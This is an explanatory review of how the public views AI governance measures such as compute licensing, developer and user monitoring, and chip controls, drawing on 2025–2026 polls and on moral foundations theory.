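# Moral Intuitions and Public Support for AI Governance: Surveillance, Compute Licensing and Who Accepts Them

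## What compute licensing and AI surveillance ask people to accept

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of the stronger proposals would require developers to ask permission before training a very large model, or let officials inspect the companies, chips and customers involved. These measures restrict firms and, in some versions, ordinary people, so their prospects in a democracy depend partly on public acceptance, meaning stated support for a measure or willingness to tolerate it.

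To explain why some people accept these measures and others object, researchers have studied trust in government, beliefs about the dangers of AI, general views of how society should be ordered, and moral intuitions, which are quick judgements that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. Moral foundations theory, a widely used account of these intuitions, traces them to a handful of concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. In most existing studies, though, researchers asked about AI regulation or surveillance in general. A person who favours "regulating AI" has not taken a position on licences for training runs, and the measures differ enough that it matters which one people are asked about.

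### Licences and weaker duties

Compute is the processing work that goes into an AI model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model takes so many of these that laws express the number in powers of ten. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need about twelve days.

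Compute licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Other rules impose duties on the developer but let training go ahead without anyone's consent. A registration rule requires the developer to put its name or its model on an official list, a reporting duty requires it to tell the government what it is doing, and a safety standard sets conditions it must meet, such as testing. A licence may include all of these duties as conditions, which is probably one reason people confuse them with licensing.

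The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold but does not require a licence. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classify it as a model with systemic risk. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold (recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The notice may therefore arrive during a training run, and neither article makes the developer stop and wait for a reply.

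The United States had a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the order required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and secure the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also separately required reporting of large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. Senate bill S. 2938 also uses 10^26 operations to define an advanced AI system, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

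Other American proposals also stop short of requiring companies to get permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties that a government might place on AI companies into four groups: giving notice before a large training run, disclosing security arrangements, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would have companies publish information about their most capable models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for sharing models with the government before release, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that this process is voluntary.

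At the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and Britain do not appear to require a licence for training runs. (China's rules are a separate question.) The nearest equivalent is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Accounts differ on whether it would require a licence for training. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a duty to submit plans before development and to get final approval before public deployment. Under that description, the bill clearly requires a licence for release, but whether it requires one for training depends on what officials could do with the plans. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorization even to develop qualifying models. Wilkins (2026),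 in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, likewise describes a permitting process for work on "advanced" AI.

The threshold is similarly unclear. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts it at 10^25 operations, while Wilkins reports that the head of a new federal department could redefine "advanced" as the technology changes. If both are right, the bill would begin as something close to compute licensing but might later use some other criterion. It has not left committee. The Congress considering it ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, this time with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

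Since 19 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce has required licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as the law firm Dechert explains in *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Officials approve where the hardware goes and whom it serves, but not training runs.

Survey questions seldom make these distinctions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended licensing to Congress, and the polling firm Morning Consult then asked US adults about more than a dozen proposals. The firm's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans* describes one as "government-issued licenses for AI development". That phrase covers a start-up's chatbot as well as a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so support for it is only weak evidence of support for a compute threshold.

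### Who is watched

"AI surveillance" can mean that officials watch the people who make AI, or that officials use AI to watch everyone else. Three terms distinguish these meanings.

Developer monitoring is oversight of AI companies, their chips and their training runs. In October 2026 the British government proposed such a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The burden falls on the companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only a few firms capable of the largest training runs, each of which does one or two a year. Other people are affected indirectly, if products arrive later or cost more.

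User monitoring means checking the identity of people who rent computing power or use AI models, or inspecting what they do. Banks already run "know your customer" checks, and some AI proposals would have cloud companies do the same before they rent out chips. The new export rule encourages such checks. Dechert notes that a data centre which later begins serving the companies in question must obtain a licence. Its operator can hardly comply without knowing who its customers are and who owns them. The operator does the paperwork, and every customer gives up some privacy, including the great majority who plan nothing dangerous.

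Population surveillance is the watching of the general public, with or without AI. One example is untargeted facial scraping, the mass collection of face images from the internet or camera footage. EU law has prohibited it since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). People bear this burden simply by being photographed, even if they have never built a model or rented a chip. Someone can consistently want officials inside AI companies and a ban on facial scraping, because both policies limit what powerful organisations can do with AI.

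### A licence that needs inspectors

Enforcement makes it hard to separate compute licensing from surveillance. If a law requires a license for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and officials can check compliance only by inspecting a company's own chips, the policy could be classed as either one.

Compute licensing can combine permission to train with on-site inspection, but the two can come separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training, and three of those would also send inspectors to the sites where the chips run. The fourth relies on cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained and controls built into the hardware. A person could accept the need for permission but object to inspectors, or the reverse, so a survey question that mentions only a licence doesn't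 measure attitudes to inspection.

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspection counts as developer monitoring even if the chips are privately owned, just as a hygiene inspection of a private restaurant's kitchen is not surveillance of the public. But thresholds can be much lower. One of the eight proposals starts regulating at 16 H100 chips, which would take about twenty years at full speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Such a rule could cover university departments, small firms and perhaps some hobbyists. The person inspected may then be developer, owner and user at once, which makes the measure closer to user monitoring.

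To find undeclared chips, six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, methods that also cover buildings with no connection to AI. Two would monitor where researchers are employed. These measures are milder than facial scraping, but they extend the burden to people outside the industry. It seems sensible to label and ask about each part of such a package separately, since respondents would learn very little about these measures from the name "compute licensing".

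### What an answer in a survey is worth

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. This shows acceptance of something like developer monitoring in general terms, but respondents can accept a policy in a survey without giving anything up. The finding doesn't show how much people care about the issue, which political scientists call salience, or whether it would change their vote.

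Landes reports that US voters considered about 45 local measures on data centres in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were concerned mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and much less about the research done inside the buildings. It is unknown whether they would also turn out to vote for a compute threshold.

Acceptance is also different from an informed preference, the view someone would hold after learning what a measure does and what its drawbacks are. Few respondents are likely to have heard of compute thresholds, and many will form an opinion within seconds of reading the question. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from many countries and warned that simple differences in terminology can produce very different responses. It also found that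 many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views, supporting AI regulation while trusting neither companies nor governments to carry it out alone.

People without a settled view on these policies may fall back on general dispositions, such as a dislike of government or a respect for authority, which would make those dispositions look important as predictors of support. Others may answer more or less at random, which would make every predictor look weak.

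### Reading the numbers

Much of the research on who accepts these measures reports correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together across people. Its square is the share of variance in one that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variance. With several predictors, the corresponding figure is R², the share of variance they account for together. Neither number shows that one thing causes the other.

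How much 4% matters depends on whether the aim is to predict individuals' views or compare groups. If people rate a licensing rule from 0 to 100 and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 20 points, guessing each person's rating from a trait correlated at 0.2 leaves errors with a spread of 19.6 points. That is hardly better than guessing the average every time. The same correlation is easier to see in groups. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who are above average on the trait will also be above average in support, compared with 44 of every 100 people below average on it. That difference could matter in a close referendum.

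A standardized coefficient is how many standard deviations the predicted answer changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. On the scale above, a coefficient of 0.2 means a 4-point change in the predicted answer.

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people invented policies, often in pairs, and randomly vary features such as the enforcing body or the penalty. The randomization lets them estimate how much each feature changes people's choices.

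A feature's marginal mean is the average rating of all policies with that feature, or the share of choices they won, whatever their other features. When people choose between two policies, a marginal mean of 0.5 means the feature neither helped nor hurt, and 0.55 means policies with it won 55% of the time.

Correlations and conjoint results often answer different questions. Take three imaginary people who rate two measures from 0 to 10:

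| Respondent | Trust in government | Licence for the largest training runs | Identity checks on people who rent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 8 | 5 |
| B | Middling | 6 | 3 |
| C | Low | 4 | 1 |

For both measures, the more a respondent trusts government, the higher the rating they give. Trust can't explain the three-point gap between the measures, though, because the gap is the same for all three respondents. Something about the measures themselves must explain it, possibly who carries the burden. A conjoint experiment could test this by randomly varying who carries the burden, but it might find a large effect without showing why A rates both measures higher than C does.

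The two can also interact. If C, who trusts government least, had rated the identity checks 4, the same as the licence, C would have shown no gap, and trust would also help to explain the gap. To detect an interaction, researchers need ratings of several measures from the same people, or a conjoint experiment that also records participants' values. A study that correlates moral values with support for "AI regulation" cannot show whether those values matter more for licences than for identity checks.

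## How much support the measures have, and how wording and party change it

In polls from 2025 and 2026, which used different samples and questions, large majorities of Americans say they want AI regulated. Support for particular measures is harder to estimate because it depends on the alternative offered and possibly on who would regulate. No public US poll appears to have included a question about licensing training runs above a compute threshold.

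### Regulation and oversight in general

In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) describes a Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. None of these figures refers to a particular rule, so someone worried about fake videos and someone worried about bioweapons could give the same answer.

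RAND's survey of 2,000 adults, which Sargent and colleagues ran in March and April 2025, measured support for something closer to developer monitoring. Respondents rated how important it was for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit, to oversee systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability" and monitor them for safety. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. The question was easy to agree with because few people object to responsible entities, and respondents could picture whichever body they already trusted.

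The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat these answers as preferences about oversight, but a person could want companies to run the systems and officials to inspect them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whom the public wants to issue licences.

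Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, on 15–18 May. In that poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Two weeks later, only 6% of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Most voters call AI regulation urgent when asked about it, but few rank AI among the issues they care about most.

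Respondents in the autumn polls showed a similar mix of worry and restraint. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the 2,051 adults interviewed on 16–18 September generally wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

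All of these polls predate the November midterms, so they can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's view of AI rules.

### Licences, size limits and chips

Many of the more specific questions come from the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that TIME describes as an advocate of caution about AI. It polls through web panels, and its main survey of 2026 used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Such people may differ from the public in ways that weighting doesn't fix. But the institute publishes the full wording of many of its questions, so readers can see what people were agreeing to.

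The AI Policy Institute's closest question to compute licensing was in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people for the news site Transformer. According to *AIPI Toplines* (2025), respondents chose between "no regulation" and "safety mandates", under which a company could release an advanced model only after a government oversight board had certified that the company had accounted for extreme risks. The mandates won by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* presents this as support for approval before deployment. That is a fair description, but the question concerned permission to release a model, not to train one, and set no compute threshold. It also combined certification with safety and security standards that some respondents might have preferred on their own.

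The same poll asked about something like a size limit, a temporary ban on building AI systems "larger than those currently in existence". Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, with 34% unsure. "Larger" could mean using more compute, but respondents may well have taken it to mean more powerful.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation also asked about prior permission, but for AI programs that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and criminal justice. Its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers 1,202 adults who read briefings and arguments from both sides in July and August 2025. Afterwards, 79% favoured requiring these programs to pass a government test for illegal conduct, bias and security flaws before anyone could use them,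 and 78% favoured letting the government audit programs already in use.

In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of 1,690 adults favoured giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. This power is weaker than a licensing requirement, since a developer could release a system unless officials stepped in. The question also covered only systems already found to be risky, whereas a licensing rule would delay safe ones too.

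The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60% of 1,023 likely voters supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it. The institute's summary of the bill says exporters would have to add "security checks" and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, companies would have to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. If respondents read only the institute's summary, the 60% is weak evidence of whether they accept location tracking.

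Cloud computing has received even less attention. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, probably from May 2024, asked 1,053 people whether to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power rented from American firms such as Google and Amazon. Of those asked, 61% were in favour, 10% were against and 30% were undecided. Cloud firms could hardly enforce such a rule without checking customers' identities, but the question didn't mention checks, and the rule would exclude only Chinese companies. It seems to be an open question whether Americans would accept identity checks on themselves, a form of user monitoring.

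For *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper, from the training programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals in March 2025. A majority supported 17 of them. Support was highest for labelling AI content, at 91%, and lowest for slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%. Across all the proposals, 80% of answers from liberal-leaning respondents were supportive, compared with 67% from conservative-leaning respondents.

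The sample was 300 people from three states, so these percentages are not national estimates. Support for the most and least popular measures differed by 53 points, while average support in the two political groups differed by only 13. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the choice of measure matters, because it sets the extremes of a list against two averages. Even so, it suggests that what a rule does may predict its support better than the respondent's politics.

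### What moves the answers

Changing the alternative has the clearest effect on support for a measure. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes a survey on 10–11 June 2026 in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. The policies included mandatory safety and security standards for advanced models, a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems, and "no regulation", which left producers free of new rules and made users responsible for any illegal activity. Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

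63% of voters chose a ban in one question and 21% chose it in another. Many of them chose the ban only to reject having no regulation, and dropped it when they could have standards instead. The institute reads the result in much the same way. Support for forbidding new data centres in the respondent's own community also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the institute changed the alternative from data centres with no AI-specific rules to data centres with guardrails.

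The same caution applies to the 78% for standards. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, and someone who only weakly supports standards may still prefer them to nothing. A better test of support for compute licensing would ask people to choose between it and a realistic alternative, such as a reporting duty.

Stating the costs has made less difference. In the January 2025 poll, 68% supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies and 9% opposed them. When the next question gave arguments on both sides, including that such rules are burdensome and deter innovation, support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. Some people may have repeated their previous answer to be consistent. But support also held up in the Maryland survey, where majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against regulation convincing and 79% still favoured the government test. In a poll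 by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

In all of these questions, though, the burden falls on companies or on the country. None describes a policy that would make respondents pay more for a product, wait longer for it or hand over an identity document. Personal burdens like these could affect support much more, particularly for user monitoring.

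Putting the government in charge may lower support, but the evidence is indirect. Verasight found 89% in favour of independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, nine points more than for the federal power to block a release. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the wording of the June survey, shows a similar gap. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release had 71% support, while letting government experts do the testing had 59%. Both questions warned of government influence or control, so the warning alone doesn't explain the gap. But the bill was a requirement, while the government testing was an arrangement that officials were already working out with companies, and this difference could also have affected the answers.

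Questions about trust fit this pattern. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, 61% trust technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Even so, respondents to the institute's June survey preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

Competition with China seems to change which rules people want more than whether they want rules. The June survey mentioned the argument for staying ahead of foreign competitors, then asked people to choose between a more active safety review and a focus on rapid development. They preferred the review by 69% to 19%. Nearly the same share, 68%, chose formal review over light-touch oversight in a question that didn't mention foreign rivals. Support for shared international safety standards was lower, at 55% to 26%, in a question where the opposing argument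 included China developing AI without restrictions. Export controls on AI had more support than the shared standards, at 64% to 16%.

In RAND's data, people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to want the US government or private firms to run advanced systems. Each extra point of worry on the ten-point scale was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", holding the other answers and demographics in the model fixed. This is a correlation between attitudes, so to measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to mention it to a random half of the sample.

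Answers about pace may be the most sensitive to wording. In the institute's survey of 1,053 people, 83% said AI progress should go slower when the only other choice was faster. When the same survey asked whether it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 50% agreed. The first question gave no option to people content with the current speed, and in the AP-NORC poll 27% said the pace was "about right". Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half of voters said in September that AI was moving too fast. Across these surveys, support for a slower pace ranges from Short and Casper's 38% to the institute's 83%.

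### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

Party gaps are small on safety standards and much larger on some other questions.

| What the question asked about | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| Required safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
| Government test before decision-making AI goes into use | Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 81% | 84% |
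| More regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 73% | 56% |
| AI is developing "too fast" | Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |
| Coordinating with other countries over acting alone | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Chip Security Act | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 57% | 68% |
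| Restricting Chinese firms' access to US cloud computing | AI Policy Institute, probably 2024 | 49% | 76% |

The smallest party gaps may not be real. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the June survey included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. With groups of that size, and allowing for the weighting, sampling error could easily produce a gap of up to 8 or 10 points where none exists, so the institute can reasonably call the differences on its main safety items negligible. In the institute's toplines, Democrats chose a temporary ban over no regulation 17 points more often than Republicans did, which contradicts its statement that the widest party gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls.

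Polls differ on which party is more supportive of AI regulation. Navigator Research found that Democrats were more supportive of increased regulation, while Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports higher support for regulating AI among Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%). Northeastern Global News reports that attitudes to regulation in a survey of all 50 states did not follow the usual divide between Republican and Democratic states. Respondents in Missouri and Washington were the most concerned about too little oversight, while those in New York and Tennessee were the most concerned about government overreach.

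The parties differed by about 20 points on international coordination in the Fox News poll, which made respondents choose between working with other countries and acting independently. The gap was only 6 points when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards in a question that compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. In the Maryland survey, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Republicans may object less to particular agreements than to the general idea of giving up independence.

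Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support measures that target China or other adversaries. Democrats are more likely to oppose local data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building them in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm and 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry, so opposition to a data centre is a poor measure of support for AI rules.

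Some politicians at opposite ends of the spectrum have also called for similar action. Senator Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing it.

Age sometimes divides people more than party does, but which age group is more concerned varies between polls. In the institute's June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. In the AP-NORC poll, concern was higher among people under 30 than among those 60 or over.

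### When both groups say yes

A value can predict support for a rule even when most people support the rule, whether or not they hold that value strongly. Suppose 90% of people who put a high value on protecting others from harm support a safety rule, along with 70% of everyone else. People in the second group are three times as likely to withhold support, at 30% against 10%, even though most of them support the rule.

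If the two groups are the same size and 90% of one and 70% of the other support a rule, overall support is 80%. The correlation between value and support is 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. If support is instead 60% in one group and 40% in the other, the gap is still 20 points and the correlation is slightly lower, at 0.2. But the two groups now have opposite majorities, so a politician can't please both.

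High overall support also limits how large the gap between groups can be. If two equal groups average 80% support, the widest possible split is 100% against 60%, but if they average 50%, it could be 100% against zero. This ceiling effect means that values may look like weak predictors of support for a popular measure partly because so few people oppose it. A scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" helps because it can separate enthusiasts from people who merely go along. In Verasight's poll, 80% would let the government block a risky system, with 45% strongly supporting the idea and 36% supporting it less strongly (the two figures add up to 81% because of rounding).

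## Moral foundations theory and what it predicts about AI governance

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain moral differences between cultures, then applied it to American politics. This work long predates public polling on AI licences, so using the theory to make predictions about AI policy requires extra assumptions.

### Intuition before reasoning

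The theory grew out of a claim about how people reach moral judgements. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes a study in which Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was harmed but still usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

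Haidt proposes that an intuition produces the moral judgement, and reasoning comes afterwards, when someone asks for a justification. He compares the person to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. People can reason their way to a moral judgement, but he thinks this is uncommon. Much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement, and he offered the model as a plausible alternative to existing theories.

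If the model is right, someone who says AI needs licences because it could cause a disaster may have disapproved of AI first and come to believe in the risk later. Haidt makes a similar point about abortion. People who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, but that correlation doesn't show that the belief produced the opposition. A correlation between perceived risk and support for AI regulation is ambiguous in the same way.

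But taboo acts are a favourable case for the model because they provoke strong feelings in almost everyone. Few people feel anything about a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Someone hearing about one for the first time may react to familiar words in the question, such as "dangerous" or "government", or may have no intuition at all.

### The five foundations

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) tried to identify the intuitions that human minds are prepared to develop. They took five works on human universals, cultural differences and the social life of primates, and counted how many mentioned each kind of situation that people or chimpanzees approve or disapprove of. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity as a fourth, drawing on research into disgust. In a footnote, they suggested loyalty to one's group as the best candidate for a fifth intuition.

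Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, gave loyalty equal standing with the others. The resulting five foundations are:

- **Care:** concern about suffering and the protection of vulnerable people.
- **Fairness:** concern about reciprocity, justice and rights.
- **Loyalty:** patriotism, sacrifice for the group and suspicion of traitors.
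- **Authority:** obedience and respect from subordinates, along with leadership and protection from those in charge.
- **Purity:** disgust at contamination or degradation, and admiration for self-control and a spiritual outlook.

Graham and colleagues divide the moral foundations into two sets, both of which limit selfishness. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individual people. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together through duties and self-restraint.

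In moral foundations theory, a foundation is an innate preparation to learn some moral lessons more easily than others, rather than a value or an opinion. Upbringing and culture then shape much of the morality a person develops. Haidt and Joseph therefore distinguish the situations a response evolved to handle from what triggers it today. Compassion evolved in response to the distress of one's own children, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Broken vending machines likewise trigger anger at being cheated.

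Humans did not evolve around anything like a data centre, so any moral reaction to one depends on what a person has learned to associate with it. One person might associate a training run with a future cancer drug, while another who is equally compassionate might associate the same run with a future weapon.

### Liberals and conservatives

Graham and colleagues ran four studies to test their prediction that liberals would rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five foundations more evenly.

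In the first study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgements of right and wrong. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to care and fairness, and lower ratings to loyalty, authority and purity. The standardized coefficients for political identity ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 in size, with age, gender, education and income held fixed.

The differences were mostly larger in the second study, in which 2,212 people in the United States also rated moral statements. More conservative participants agreed less with statements about care (−0.32) and fairness (−0.43), and more with those about loyalty (0.67), authority (0.62) and purity (0.57). These coefficients come from a model designed to remove measurement error, so correlations between ordinary scores would be smaller. The correction matters because answers to related statements were not very consistent.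 The four loyalty statements scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency.

In the third study, 8,193 visitors to a website said how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog, burn their country's flag in private or curse their parents. As predicted, conservatives asked for more money than liberals did to violate the binding foundations. But once the researchers accounted for religious attendance and other characteristics, conservatives were also slightly more reluctant to violate care and fairness. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives dislike moral trade-offs in general, but they formed this explanation after seeing the result.

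The fourth study compared 69 sermons from liberal Unitarian churches with 34 from conservative Southern Baptist churches. Unitarian preachers used more words connected with group loyalty, contrary to the prediction. When raters read the most influential words in context, they found that Unitarians often used them to reject group loyalty, and the difference reversed. The same problem could arise in research on AI policy, where a person who talks a lot about authority may be complaining about it.

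These are differences of degree, since people across the political spectrum in the first study rated care and fairness as highly relevant. The participants were volunteers on websites, so the exact figures don't describe the American public. Graham and colleagues leave open whether moral concerns shape people's politics or people adopt the concerns of the side they have joined.

### How the questionnaire works

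*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, developed to measure all five concerns. The self-scoring version (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 30 scored questions and two more used to detect people who aren't paying attention, one of which asks whether being good at maths is relevant to right and wrong.

In the first half of the questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgements. One fairness consideration is whether someone was denied their rights. In the second half, people rate how much they agree with statements. One authority statement is that, if they were a soldier, they would obey an order they disagreed with because it was their duty.

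Every answer scores from 0 to 5. Each foundation has three questions in each half, so its total runs from 0 to 30. Someone who answers the six care questions with 4, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 4 has a care score of 20, close to the average of 20.2 for politically moderate Americans. Moderates average 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

Researchers who want a shorter questionnaire for an opinion poll have limited room to cut. On the website of his book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt writes that 20 questions is the shortest version he and his colleagues will endorse, and he calls measures with two questions per foundation extremely poor. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, criticize even the full version, finding that a five-foundation model fits people's answers poorly.

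The questions also relate only loosely to AI policy. The authority questions cover respect, tradition, disorder, military duty and the roles of men and women, but not whether regulators are competent or honest. Only one of the six purity questions mentions things being unnatural. The others concern disgust, decency, chastity and God's approval, so a high purity score may reflect a person's religion more than their feelings towards machines.

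Some questions used to measure moral foundations could overlap with the policy opinions they are used to predict. In their 2009 paper, Graham and colleagues included a fairness statement that the fight against terrorism will require violating some people's rights, and counted agreement as a lower fairness score. Using that statement to predict acceptance of surveillance would partly mean measuring the same opinion twice. The 30-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire leaves it out.

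Researchers can instead ask people to judge short scenes. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) describes a set of 116 scenes that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Most show someone violating a single foundation. People rate how wrong the behaviour is, which is closer to an intuitive judgement than rating an abstract consideration.

### Liberty and two kinds of fairness

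The original five foundations don't include a dislike of being controlled, an obvious gap for anyone studying licences and surveillance. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) examined this dislike in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, using a large web sample that included 11,994 self-described libertarians. The libertarians put more weight on individual liberty than liberals and conservatives did, and less on every other moral principle.

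That finding supports treating liberty as a separate concern, since the five-foundation questionnaire would make these people appear to care little about morality. It doesn't show that liberty is an innate foundation, because people who call themselves libertarians can be expected to value liberty. Landy and Bartels (2018) note that researchers have tested liberty less thoroughly than the other five foundations, and class it as individualizing, alongside care and fairness. A conference poster, *Liberal Conservative Differences on Moral Foundations and Social Political Values* (2014), reports that people who valued liberty more also scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, which doesn't fit that grouping. A poster is weak evidence, but this one suggests that "liberty" means different things to different people.

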